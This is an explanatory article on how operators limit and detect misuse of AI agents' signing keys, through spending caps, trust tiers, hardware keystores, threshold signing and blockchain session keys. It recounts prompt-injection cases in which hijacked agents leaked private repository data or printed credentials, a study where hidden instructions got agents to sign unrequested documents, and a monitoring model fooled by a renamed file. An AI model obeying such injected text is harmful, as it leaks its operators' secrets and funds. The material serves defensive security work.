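# Limiting and detecting the misuse of an AI agent's stolen signing key

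## Signing keys, AI agents and what a thief gains

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing code, placing an order or publishing a package, and other software carries them out. Most of these actions involve sending a request to a service that someone else runs. The service needs a way to identify the agent, such as a digital signature. The agent's operator generates a pair of linked numbers, a secret signing key and a public key that anyone may see. The agent signs each request with the signing key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. Anyone who copies the signing key can send requests that pass the same check.

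Stronger cryptography does not help once a thief has a copy of the key, so the defences mostly involve limiting what the key can do and detecting its misuse. An operator can restrict what any one key may do and how fast, plant traps that only an intruder would touch, and get every service to refuse the key once the theft is discovered. How much these measures help depends on what the thief took and how, as an imaginary purchasing agent can illustrate. The agent works for a mid-sized company, buys supplies from 60 approved suppliers through an ordering service, and signs every order.

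### One signed order

Suppose the agent decides to buy $1,400 of printer toner. Its software writes a web request with a method (POST, which is used to submit data), the address of the ordering service, some header lines, and a body that holds the item, the price and the delivery address. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman et al., 2024) is the internet standard for signing such a request. The sender picks the parts of the request that the signature will cover, writes them out in a strict format called the signature base, and signs that text. The sender then attaches the signature, the list of covered parts and an identifier for the key to the request. The signature covers the body only indirectly, through a header that contains a short fingerprint of it. If the sender leaves that header out of the signature, somebody along the route could change the delivery address and the signature would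 still verify.

*HTTP Message Signatures*, a company explainer from OpenLink Software, lists the steps a service takes to verify a signed request. The service checks that the signature meets its own policy, looks up the public key by its identifier, rebuilds the signature base from the request it received, and verifies the signature and the timestamps. If any step fails, the service returns an error.

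Some designs for agents make the signature cover more information. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a signer, separate from the agent, that signs the action itself, the identity of the receiving service, a single-use challenge from that service, a counter that only goes up, and a fingerprint of a "mandate", the statement in which a named human has set out what the agent may do. The service checks each of these, and that nobody has revoked the key, before it lets the agent proceed. The design has a single author and no full implementation so far.

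The signer uses the signing key *s* to compute a signature σ = Sign(*s*, *m*) on the message *m*. The service then uses the public key *p* to compute Verify(*p*, *m*, σ), which is true when somebody used *s* to sign exactly *m*. The result doesn't show which person or machine used *s*, or why. The challenge, the counter and the timestamp stop an eavesdropper from resending last week's toner order, but a thief who has *s* can sign a new order with a new timestamp. The service keeps a register that links *p* to "the purchasing agent", and the register is right only while nobody else can use *s*. An agent that a fraudster has talked into a bad purchase also produces a valid signature.

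### Signing keys, bearer tokens and short-lived tokens

Many agents sign nothing and instead hold a bearer token, a string that works for anyone who presents it, such as the API key a program sends to an online service. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* describes this arrangement in many plugins of Microsoft's Security Copilot. An administrator creates a long-lived token and uploads it to Microsoft's servers, and Copilot sends it in the header of every request to the protected system. Any log or relay that records those headers then has a copy of the token. An agent with a signing key sends only a signature made with the key, so someone who intercepts a request gets a signature over that one message and not the key itself.

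A service issues a short-lived access token after accepting another credential, and the token expires, perhaps after an hour. Many of these tokens are still bearer tokens. Ganesan's design uses DPoP, an existing standard that ties the token to a key the client holds, so a copied token is useless without that key.

Short token lifetimes can seem more protective than they are, because a thief may steal the signing key that the agent uses to obtain tokens. A stolen one-hour token works for an hour at most, but a thief with the key can get a new token every hour until somebody revokes the key.

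### Three compromises

Key theft means an outsider has a usable copy of the key. The thief can sign orders from anywhere at any hour, and wiping the purchasing agent's server doesn't prevent this, because the copy is elsewhere.

Signer access is narrower. The intruder can get the signer to produce signatures but cannot copy the key, perhaps because secure hardware holds it. A malicious software package on the purchasing agent's server might do this by passing forged orders to the signer. Ganesan includes such an intruder in the threat model as "co-resident code" and has the signer refuse requests from any process it did not launch, but concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process asked for a signature. The abuse ends when the company removes the intruder from the machine, unless the signer has already issued something the intruder can take away and use later.

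The remaining case is prompt injection, in which the agent itself sends the harmful request because it has read hostile text and followed the instructions in it. Nobody has touched the key or the signer. For the purchasing agent, the hostile text could be a line on a supplier's product page with an instruction to order 200 units for a different address.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with an agent connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects agents to tools. The researchers posted a malicious issue (a public bug report) in a public repository, and the user asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, fetched data from the user's private repositories, including the user's salary, and published it in a public pull request (a proposed code change). The agent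 used its own credential throughout, and the attacker never saw that credential.

A steered agent can also leak its key if it can read the key. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an attack called "Comment and Control", in which the security engineer Aonan Guan and two colleagues hijacked three vendors' coding agents with text in pull-request titles, comments and issues. Anthropic's agent ran commands, extracted credentials and printed them as a security finding or in a log. Google's agent revealed a full API key. All three vendors confirmed the findings.

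METR, an AI research organisation, lost a key to a real attacker in much the same way. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, the attacker found an exposed agent dashboard, prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the attacker used about $600,000 in credits, or nearly $29,000 a day. A thief can use the computing power without a further break-in, or sell access to it. Google's threat analysts found that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. A key to a code repository or a cloud account also gives the thief access to source code and stored data.

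### Measuring the damage

The terms below describe how far a compromise reaches and how long it lasts. The purchasing agent's figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | Everything a thief can reach or change with one stolen credential | Orders from all 60 suppliers, the list of delivery addresses, four years of invoices |
| Trust tier | A class of agents that share the same ceiling on permitted actions | "Routine buyer": no order above $2,000 and no new suppliers |
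| Velocity cap | A limit on how much an agent may do in a given time | $5,000 of orders in any 24 hours |
| Tripwire | An object or rule that legitimate use should never touch, so that any contact raises an alarm | A dummy supplier in the catalogue, from which the agent has no reason to buy |
| Exposure window | The time from the theft of a key until every receiving service refuses it | A thief copies the key on Monday at 09:00. The ordering service refuses it from Tuesday, the invoice archive only from Wednesday at 15:00: 54 hours |

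The invoices are harder to protect because a dollar cap doesn't stop a thief from reading them, and a later refund doesn't make the prices secret again.

### How agent credentials leak

Ganesan tabulates five incidents from 2025 and 2026. Researchers carried out two of them, the GitHub demonstration and Comment and Control. A third entry covers exploits against coding agents, such as crafted branch names that extracted tokens. The other two were large-scale criminal thefts.

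In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The code searched developers' machines for GitHub tokens, cloud credentials and SSH private keys (which are signing keys in the strict sense) and posted what it found to public repositories. Ganesan reports that 2,349 credentials were stolen from 1,079 developer machines. The number comes from *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) by GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked secrets. GitGuardian counted 1,079 *repositories* with at least one secret in them, though its own summary also calls these machines. About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. A day later the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which added another 82,901 exposed secrets to the attack's blast radius.

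The Shai-Hulud worm also uses the credentials it steals to spread. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes the wave of August 2026, which compromised over 400 packages on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code. The worm looks for more than 300 patterns of credential, including SSH private keys and the keys of AI tools. When it finds an npm token, it republishes itself in every package the victim can publish, but only if the token has write permission and can skip two-factor authentication. A token that lacks either permission still goes to the thief but cannot be used to spread the worm.

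Both campaigns depended on credentials stored in files or settings that any local program could read. Agents' credentials end up there mostly because people follow the setup instructions. MCP servers, the small programs that give an agent access to a tool, often need a credential for the service behind the tool. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that most servers take this credential from the command line or from environment variables, which are often filled from a configuration file. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab worked this way. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) adds that popular setup guides show the key inside a file that developers then commit to shared code.

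Ganesan also cites a survey of how common such keys are. It reports that of 5,205 MCP servers, 88% require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth, a standard through which a user can grant a program limited access. The survey, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* by Skverer (2025) for the security vendor Astrix, is less reliable than the decimals suggest. Skverer had a language model read the introductory README files of 5,205 repositories, but did not examine the servers' code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, which leaves some 3,600. Skverer also doubts the 88%. A category called "unknown" accounts for 26.4% of servers, and 53, 8.5 and 26.4 add up to about 88, so the model seems to have identified a definite type of credential for only about 62%. Within that group, static credentials outnumber OAuth by six to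 one, so they would still be more common even if the model had misread many of the files.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved code changes) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Most have no known connection with agents. Secrets for AI services came to 1,275,105, up 81%, and MCP configuration files held 24,008, of which GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 worked. The figure of 2,117 is the closest to a count of agents' own leaked credentials, but it is a minimum, because it leaves out private repositories and GitGuardian cannot test every kind of secret. Coding agents also leak secrets themselves, though perhaps fewer than they did. Commits co-written by Anthropic's Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 in August 2025, about 2.4 times the human rate, and had fallen to roughly the human rate by December.

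Nearly all of these are bearer tokens. The best evidence on signing keys comes from a joint study in which GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with the public logs of website certificates. They matched 4.5% of the keys to a trusted certificate, and half of the matched keys had a valid one when they leaked. GitGuardian estimates that this amounts to more than 4,000 compromised website certificates a year. Those keys belong to web servers. None of these counts separates out the signing keys of AI agents, so how often those leak is unknown.

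### Why agents are a harder case

Keys held by ordinary programs get stolen too, but one difference with agents is their speed. The purchasing agent might legitimately place forty orders in a minute after a stock count, without a human checking each one, so a thief's burst of orders may not look unusual. Human confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, asks by default before each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

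Agents also behave less predictably than a payroll script, which does the same thing every month. The Nx attackers tried to use the AI tools on 366 of the infected systems to write an inventory of files, and only 95 produced it. GitGuardian attributes much of the gap to refusals, some explicit, though a tool that failed to start would leave the same trace. This variation helps defenders when an agent declines a malicious instruction, but it also makes normal behaviour harder to define, and so makes it harder to spot somebody else using the key.

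Unlike a payroll script, an AI agent may also take instructions from the text it processes. A purchasing agent has to read product pages and suppliers' emails to do its job, and any of them may contain a command. Guan complained that the coding agents kept powerful tools and secrets in the same place where they processed text from strangers. Anthropic responded to his report by disallowing one tool, a command that lists running processes. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work in principle with a different payload, though he had not attempted a full bypass.

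## Where limits must be enforced to survive key theft

Suppose the company wants to limit its purchasing agent to $5,000 of orders a day. It could write the cap into the agent's software, program the signer to refuse any order that would exceed the cap, or have the ordering service count the agent's orders and reject the excess. All three work about equally well in normal use, but they differ once someone else is placing the orders.

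| Where the cap sits | Key theft | Signer access | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Lost. The thief never runs the agent's software | Lost. The intruder sends orders straight to the signer | Unreliable as an instruction to the model. Holds as code that the agent cannot edit or go around |
| At the signer | Lost. The thief signs on another machine | Holds, if the intruder cannot edit the signer's rules | Holds |
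| At the receiving service | Holds | Holds | Holds |

"Holds" means that the losses stop at $5,000 a day, not that they stop.

A limit enforced by the signer doesn't restrict a thief who has copied the raw key, because the thief can sign on another machine that has no limit. The ordering service's limit still works, because every order must reach that service to take effect. Each service can count only the requests it receives, so the invoice archive needs its own limit.

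All this assumes that the agent's key cannot change the cap. If the ordering service accepts a "raise my limit" request signed with that key, the thief will send one before ordering. A limit written into the signed order does not stop the thief either. A "maximum $2,000" field restricts whoever handles that order afterwards, but the thief can sign a new order with a higher maximum.

### Limits on the agent's side

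Ganesan traces the exploits against coding agents to controls that ran inside the agent, where a repository's contents could disable them. In some cases, a settings file in the repository bypassed the prompt that asks the user whether to trust the repository.

One remedy is to move the rules to another machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that every tool call from the agent must pass through. The gateway holds the policy, the users' keys and the secrets for the services behind it, and the agent has no credentials to read or change them. The gateway verifies who sent each message and then applies rules about roles, file paths, web addresses, recipients and rates. By default it refuses any tool the policy doesn't list. Refused calls don't count towards the rate limit, so an attacker can't use them to use up the agent's allowance. This limits what a steered agent, or an intruder on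 the agent's machine, can do. But somebody who copied a service's secret out of the gateway could bypass its rules by calling that service directly.

Limits enforced at a signer also depend on the key not being reachable by another route. *AESP* (2026) describes a payment protocol for agents that puts a policy gate in front of the signing code. According to the paper, a compromised agent bypasses the gate if its process can call the signing functions directly. The protocol can't prevent such calls by itself, so whoever sets up the host machine must block them.

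### Hardware that keeps the key

A hardware security module is a device that generates a key, stores it and returns only finished signatures. Many laptops and servers contain a similar, smaller device called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's other software, including the operating system, cannot read. With any of these, an outsider who would otherwise have copied the key can only request signatures, so the signer's limits still apply.

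Ganesan's design includes a scale that services can use to judge how well an agent's key is protected. Level 0 covers keys in ordinary software, and level 1 covers keystores without isolated hardware. At level 2, the key sits in dedicated hardware, but the rest of the machine is exposed. At level 3, a trusted execution environment also isolates the agent's code and releases the key only if the software matches an expected measurement. A service could require level 2 before letting an agent publish a package. Level 3 stops an attacker who has tampered with the agent's software image, but an untampered agent can still read a hostile product page and follow its instructions.

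Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, measured how often agents misuse a key they cannot copy. The two researchers, at a Huawei hardware security lab in Helsinki, gave agents a keystore as an MCP tool and hid instructions in the documents the agents read. They wrote four attack goals: sign a leaked budget, sign a doctored contract, sign a planted file before starting the real task, and print the private key. They combined each goal with three ordinary tasks to make 12 scenarios. Three models went through each scenario four times with the defences off and four times with them on, for 144 trials in each condition. A system prompt told the models to follow all instructions, so that the models' own caution would not make the defences look more effective than they were. The researchers left out a fourth model because it had resisted nearly every attack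 without the defences.

With the defences off, 18.1% of the 144 attacks succeeded. In 108 of these trials, the keystore held the key and only the surrounding checks were missing. The reported rates imply that 18 of the 108 (about 17%) still produced a signature the operator hadn't asked for, so hardware alone did not prevent misuse. In the other 36 trials, the key was in an ordinary file, and the agent printed it in 8 of them. With the defences on, none of the 144 attacks succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%.

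That zero mostly follows from the test's design. Before each protected trial, the test software registered a fingerprint of the one document the agent was supposed to sign, and the signer rejected everything else. There was also no key file left to print. The purchasing company could register a fingerprint in the same way when an employee has approved an exact order in advance. More often, the agent decides what to buy after reading the product pages, so there is nothing to fingerprint beforehand.

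The researchers rely on human approval for such cases. In a further test, with 30 trials per model, poisoned tool descriptions redirected the signature in 87% of trials with one model and 100% with another. Requiring approval reduced both rates to zero, but no human took part. The approval requests timed out, which counted as a refusal, and in the trials of legitimate work the test software approved requests automatically. Whether a busy employee would notice the wrong document is unknown.

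The researchers also had a second language model judge whether each request matched the user's instructions. It blocked all 60 attempts to have `appendix_b.txt` signed in place of `contract.txt`. When they renamed the substitute `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the judge blocked none of 60 attempts. They don't rely on the judge for security, which seems right.

As for caps, the study has one small direct test. Twenty attempts to sign more often than the session's quota allowed all failed.

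The attack trials ran on a software emulator of a hardware module. A physical TPM went through only functional and speed tests, and with 20 agents signing at once, 67 of 100 calls failed because the chip was so slow that their sessions expired. The study does not model physical attacks on the module, attacks that infer the key from timing, or an intruder who controls the operating system's kernel. The kernel case matters most for limits because the checks run as ordinary software outside the hardware, so such an intruder could skip them and request signatures from the module directly. Sambrook and Sovio describe a milder version of this problem in their own set-up, where the configuration for ordinary use of Git, the version-control tool, reaches the module without passing any of the checks. They therefore insist that the agent and the human tools never share a key.

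### Splitting the key

Threshold signing needs no special hardware, and it lets an attacker who compromises the agent request signatures but not copy the key, because the whole key never exists in one place. Each of *n* parties holds a share of the key, and any *t* of them can produce a signature together, but fewer cannot. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, suggests giving shares to the agent's machine, the user's own device and a policy service that refuses to sign anything over the limit.

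The choice of *t* determines whether the policy service's limit can be bypassed. Algithami notes that an optional policy signer is only advisory, while a mandatory one stops all signing whenever it goes offline. A common compromise is to require two of three shares, so that one failure doesn't freeze the account. But if the agent's machine, the user's phone and the policy service each hold one share, the machine and the phone can sign without the policy service, so an intruder who controls both has no limit. Signing also takes several rounds of messages, which slows it down and gives an attacker who can't steal anything a way to block it.

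A threshold signature looks like any other to the receiving service, so the signer still has to enforce the limit, even though it is now spread over several machines. Anyone who collects *t* shares has the equivalent of the raw key.

### What signer access is still worth

An intruder with access to the purchasing agent's signer can place fraudulent orders up to the cap every day until somebody notices, or collect signatures to use after the company has cleaned the machine.

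The value of a collected signature depends on what the receiving service does with it. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13 kinds of signed object that agents can use to pay in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency. An unsubmitted signed transfer can stay valid indefinitely unless someone uses up its serial number. Another object, the permit, has a deadline that is easy to misread. Suppose a buyer approves $25 for a coffee merchant by Friday, and the wallet signs a permit for that amount, merchant and date. Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit. Once submitted, it creates a standing allowance, and someone who steals the merchant's key a month later can send the $25 to any address.

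A signer that checks only the amount will approve this permit. To be safe, the signed object must fix who gets paid, the total, and when the money can move. The researchers built a checker for these conditions, which rejected all 1,680 test objects that allowed a forbidden transfer and accepted the 450 that did not. Of the rejected objects, 265 had passed both a list of allowed addresses and a check of the displayed fields and expiry date. The same team wrote the checker and most of the attacks, so an outside test would be more convincing. They also assume that nobody has stolen the payer's key, and a thief with the raw key could sign without going through the checker.

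### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator combines a hardware-backed signer with checks at the receiving service. For the purchasing agent it would work as follows.

1. When the agent first registers with the ordering service, the authenticator (the signer) creates a key pair in secure hardware for that one agent and that one service. A copy of the key would be useless at the invoice archive.
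2. The authenticator shows a named employee a draft mandate in plain language. The mandate identifies the agent's key and lists the services and actions it may use, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry date. The employee signs it with a passkey, the kind of login key that phones and laptops already hold, and the ordering service registers it.
3. When the agent wants to place an order, the software that launched the agent takes the service's address from the live connection and passes it to the authenticator. The language model cannot supply this address, so hostile text cannot obtain a signature for a lookalike site.
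4. The authenticator compares the order with the mandate and signs if it is routine. If the mandate lists the action as high-risk, the authenticator first sends a summary to the employee's phone. The employee's passkey then signs that single action, so nobody can reuse the approval for another.
5. The ordering service verifies the signature and what it covers, including the counter. It also checks that the mandate is current and permits the action, that the key's protection level is high enough, and that any required human approval is attached.
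6. The service issues a short-lived access token bound to the agent's key through DPoP.

The ordering service's own check of the mandate would survive key theft. A thief with a raw copy of the key could request only the listed actions, and couldn't forge the employee's approval for a high-risk one. Routine orders are less well protected because the mandate, as Ganesan describes it, has no running total. The thief could place one acceptable order after another unless the ordering service also counted them.

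Some services won't support any of this. For those, the authenticator would get an ordinary token through a broker and keep it away from the model, so only the signer would enforce the mandate.

Ganesan has not fully implemented the design and reports no measurements. The paper's table of past incidents lists the Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm as attacks the design would block, but these are one author's judgements from incident reports. The threat model excludes an intruder with administrator rights on the machine, who could defeat the check on which program is requesting a signature. Ganesan also expects people to tire of approval requests, and leaves the question of how carefully they read them to later user studies.

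### Session keys and limits in a contract

On a blockchain, the receiving service can be a smart contract, a program that the network's computers all run with the same result. Anyone who holds the one private key to an ordinary blockchain account can control it. A smart account is a contract that holds the money, and its code determines which signatures are accepted. ERC-4337, a standard for such accounts on the Ethereum blockchain, separates this check from the payment. The agent signs a request, and an intermediary submits it to a shared contract. That contract calls the account's validation code and carries out the request only if the code accepts it.

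The owner can give the agent a session key, which the account accepts only until a certain date, up to a certain amount and for certain recipients or contracts. A thief who copies the session key is bound by the same limits as the agent, because the account's validation code runs on the network and not on the agent's machine. Algithami warns that badly written validation code, or permissions that are too broad, bring back the risks of an ordinary account.

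The blockchain Tempo builds the same idea into its protocol. Its *Account Keychain Precompile* supports access keys with an expiry date, a spending limit for each token, and a list of the contracts, functions and recipients that the key may use. In the setup described in Viem's developer guide *Access Keys*, the main key signs the authorization once and then stays offline while the limited key does the daily signing. Tempo's proposal *TIP-1011* explains that an earlier version of the precompile had only one-time spending limits, which could not express an allowance such as 10 USDC a month (USDC is a stablecoin worth a dollar), and adds limits that reset at fixed intervals.

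MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of an app that may spend 10 USDC of a user's money each day for a month. The app can redeem this permission through a session account, which MetaMask notes holds no tokens itself. A thief with the session account's key can use whatever remains of the allowance but has no tokens to steal from the account itself.

A spending limit shown to the user may not survive theft of the signing key. Ethereum's *ERC-7715* standardises how an app asks a wallet for a permission, with an amount and an expiry date, but leaves open how the wallet enforces those terms. Two wallets could both show "10 USDC a day" while one enforces the limit in a contract and the other only in its own software, by refusing to sign transactions above it. Anyone who copied the second wallet's signing key could bypass the limit.

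The agent must also never hold the account owner's key. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) proves that if a smart account's rules ultimately depend on one owner-controlled key, the holder of that key can always send the account's assets beyond the reach of an enforcement mechanism. The paper describes this set-up as the dominant one at present. If an operator gives the agent the owner key for convenience, a thief who steals it can bypass the limits in the account's contract.

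A token's contract may also enforce only some of the terms a buyer sets. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase through which agents pay for web resources. A buyer's mandate may name the merchant, the amount, the order and the intermediary who should submit the payment. In the main x402 scheme, the token's contract checks the merchant's address, the amount and the time window, but not the order or the intermediary. Of 26,653 USDC authorizations that the researchers sampled on one network, 98.7% went by a route that any holder of the signature could have used. The holder couldn't redirect the money or increase the amount, but could submit the payment without permission or pass it off as payment for another order at the same price. Someone who has an ordinary account's key, rather than just a signature, can sign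 a new payment to a different address, and the token's contract will accept it.

Contract limits also have drawbacks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing spending caps, time windows and lists of approved recipients as close to the wallet as possible, but warns that rules on a blockchain can be rigid, expensive and too public for a company's internal policies. A contract also can't easily determine whether an approved supplier is a sensible choice for this order. The purchasing company might therefore enforce the $5,000 cap in the contract, where a thief can't get around it, and leave the choice of toner to software that is easier to change.

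### Keys above the agent

Whoever sets the ordering service's cap also has a key or a login, and a thief who steals it can raise the purchasing agent's limit from $5,000 a day to $5 million. If the thief can also register agents, they can leave every limit alone and create a hundred new agents, which is harder to notice. Together, the new agents can order $500,000 of goods a day while each stays within its $5,000 cap.

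A Tempo account can have admin keys as well as limited access keys. Viem's *Admin Access Keys* describes admin keys as unrestricted and able to manage every other key on the account, so an agent that holds one has no effective limit. It recommends guarding admin keys as carefully as the main key, storing them so that software can't extract them, keeping their number small, and using limited keys for everyday spending.

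Keys that issue credentials can be harder to recognise, because they may never spend anything themselves. *HDP* (2026) is a protocol that records how a human's authority passes from one agent to the next. In version 0.1, only the issuer's key signs each step, so a thief who has it could write a valid record in which a human had authorised any agent to do anything the format can express. The planned version 0.2 gives each agent its own signing key. AESP concentrates risk similarly, since it derives the agents' keys from a human's master key. Whoever steals the master key can compute every agent's key.

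In Ganesan's design the employee's passkey signs the mandates, so it is the key to protect. The identity provider, the company system that confirms users' identities and may decide which services an agent can reach, also needs protection, but Ganesan excludes its compromise from the threat model. An agent may delegate to child agents, and each child's mandate must be no wider than its parent's in services, actions and expiry. As described, this rule does not limit the number of children.

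The keys that raise limits and register agents are easier to protect than the agent's own key, because they are used far less often than its forty times a minute. The company can keep the administrator's key offline and use threshold signing to require two people for any increase in a limit. The ordering service can also delay each increase by a day and notify a second employee, while letting reductions take effect at once. A thief who can register new agents could get around the limits on each agent by creating many of them, so the service also needs a ceiling on the company's total orders. That ceiling must be controlled by a different key from the one that registers agents, or the thief could raise it too.

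## Separating agents into trust tiers

A ceiling on the company's total orders stops a thief only after they have spent as much as the company can afford to lose. Trust tiers can stop most thefts well before that point. Suppose the purchasing company now runs 100 agents. Ninety are routine buyers, which may each order $100 of supplies a day, and ten are senior buyers, which may each order $10,000. A thief who copies a routine buyer's key should be able to order only $100 of supplies a day. The actual figure may be much higher if several agents share a key or if a routine buyer can get a senior one to act for it.

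### What a tier can be based on

The most direct way to assign agents to tiers is by the harm their actions can do and how easily someone can undo those actions. The company can cancel a toner order until the supplier ships it, so an agent that handles routine purchases can place one alone. A payment to a new bank account is harder to recover. Reading the invoice archive spends no money, but it belongs in a high tier because nobody can undo it.

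*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes giving each credential that an agent might ask to use, such as the password to a payment service, a risk tier from T0 to T3. Only humans may use T0 credentials, which are the most sensitive. An agent's certificate, a signed record of what the agent is and may do, sets the most sensitive tier that the agent can use. In Zhou's test system, a coordinating agent is at T1 ("high"), agents for research, analysis and writing are at T2, and a reviewing agent is at T3 ("monitored").

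The tier numbering makes a programming error easy, because lower numbers mark more sensitive credentials. Zhou's pseudocode refuses access if the credential's tier is "greater" than the agent's maximum, where "greater" has to mean more sensitive. A programmer who compared the numerals instead would let a T3 agent use a T0 credential.

Some tools are hard to place in any tier. Zhou separates bounded tools, such as web search, from unbounded ones, such as running code. A certificate can record that an agent may run code, but not what the code will do. The safe choice is to rank such an agent by the most harmful thing its code could reach.

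A tier can also depend on evidence about the agent. An auditor can rerun an agent's model on recorded input and compare the result with the original output, which may reveal that somebody has swapped the model. Zhou moves an agent down one tier if its operator doesn't commit to reproducible output. Zhou also tested nine models, most since superseded, for reproducibility on 100 prompts with the randomness setting at zero. The share of characters that matched position by position ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5.

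This score is a weak basis for trust when the output is prose. One extra word near the start shifts every later character, so Zhou lowers the pass mark for prose to 0.10. But outputs from different providers' models matched at 0.114 on average, so an average output from a swapped model would pass. The paper mistakenly describes 0.114 as far below the pass mark. Even a perfect check would only confirm that the right model ran, which does not protect against prompt injection. Another kind of evidence is past behaviour, which some designs turn into a score that raises or lowers an agent's limits.

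*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of protocols through which agents from different organisations can identify and trust each other. It uses "tier" in a different sense, with three tiers that rank the places where an agent can keep its private key.

| | Zhou's tiers | InterSAGE's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| What the tier ranks | Sensitivity of the credentials an agent may use | Protection of the agent's own key |
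| Meaning of 1 | The highest authority an agent can have | A file that only one user account can read, for development and testing |
| Meaning of 2 | Less authority than T1 | The operating system's keychain, for production |
| Meaning of 3 | The least authority, "monitored" | Protected hardware, for high-assurance use |
| Effect on a thief with a copy of the key | Limits which credentials the thief can use | None |

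An agent in "tier 1" has great authority under one scheme and a poorly protected key under the other, so a company that uses both would do better to give the tiers names instead of numbers.

InterSAGE's tiers affect how likely a key is to be stolen, while a separate list of permissions limits what the thief can do with it. Zou and colleagues state that the key never leaves its trust boundary in any tier, but they assume in their threat model that an attacker can't extract it. That assumption is generous for a key in an ordinary file, since the Nx malware collected SSH private keys from developers' machines.

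A company can combine these bases by giving each agent the lowest ceiling that any of them supports. If an agent's job as a senior buyer justifies $10,000 a day, but its key is stored in a file that the company trusts with only $100 a day, the agent gets $100 until someone moves the key into hardware. Averaging the ratings would be a mistake, because guarding the key well doesn't stop strangers from persuading the agent to place bad orders.

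### What one stolen key exposes

Suppose 90 routine buying agents are each capped at $100 a day and ten senior ones at $10,000. The ordering service enforces the caps, because a thief with a stolen key might bypass a cap enforced elsewhere. Together, the routine buyers can order up to $9,000 a day and the senior buyers up to $100,000. If all 100 agents sign with the same key, a thief who steals it can place orders in every agent's name, up to $109,000 a day.

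| Arrangement | Theft from a routine buyer | Theft from a senior buyer | Average over all 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all agents | $109,000 a day | $109,000 a day | $109,000 a day |
| One key per tier | $9,000 a day | $100,000 a day | $18,100 a day |
| One key per agent | $100 a day | $10,000 a day | $1,090 a day |

The averages assume that the thief breaks into one agent's machine at random. One key per tier protects the senior buyers from a theft at a routine buyer, but a theft at any senior buyer still exposes all ten. Most of the remaining exposure is in the senior tier, so a company that can't manage 100 keys could give each of the ten senior buyers its own key and have the routine buyers share one. With those 11 keys, the worst theft would expose $10,000 a day.

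Separate keys do not always reduce the expected loss. Suppose a key has the same small chance *p* of leaking from any one place in a year. With one key per agent, there are 100 places, and an average leak exposes $1,090 a day, so the expected exposure is 100 × *p* × $1,090 = *p* × $109,000. If the company instead keeps one shared key in a single central signer, there is only one place, and the expected exposure is again *p* × $109,000. (A shared key copied to all 100 machines is a hundred times worse.)

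Separate keys replace a rare loss of $109,000 a day with more frequent losses of at most $10,000, which the company can more easily absorb. They also let it revoke one agent's key without stopping the other 99. A company that can guard one signer much better than 100 machines might still have a lower expected loss with the shared key, but its largest possible daily loss would be much higher.

### What keeps a boundary in place

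Separate keys are useful only if the receiving service checks which key may do what. In 2023 Microsoft's enterprise mail service failed to do this. A group operating from China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a 2016 signing key that Microsoft used to issue login tokens for consumer accounts such as Outlook.com. The key should not have worked for business and government mailboxes, but a flaw in the token check let the enterprise service accept tokens signed with it.

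The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the breach. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes its finding that the stolen key and the flaw together gave the group full access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. This key was more powerful than an agent's own key because its holder could issue tokens in other people's names.

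Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* says the breach compromised the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* counts 25 organisations and dates the intrusion to 15 May 2023. Microsoft began investigating on 16 June, after a customer complained.

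Microsoft's explanation of the theft later came into doubt. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) says the major investigations ended in September 2023. iTnews' *Crash log exposed Microsoft Outlook keys to threat actor* reported at the time Microsoft's conclusion that a crash had written the key into a diagnostic file, which the group had reached through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft updated its explanation in March 2024, and Help Net Security reported that April that the company still did not know how the group had stolen the key.

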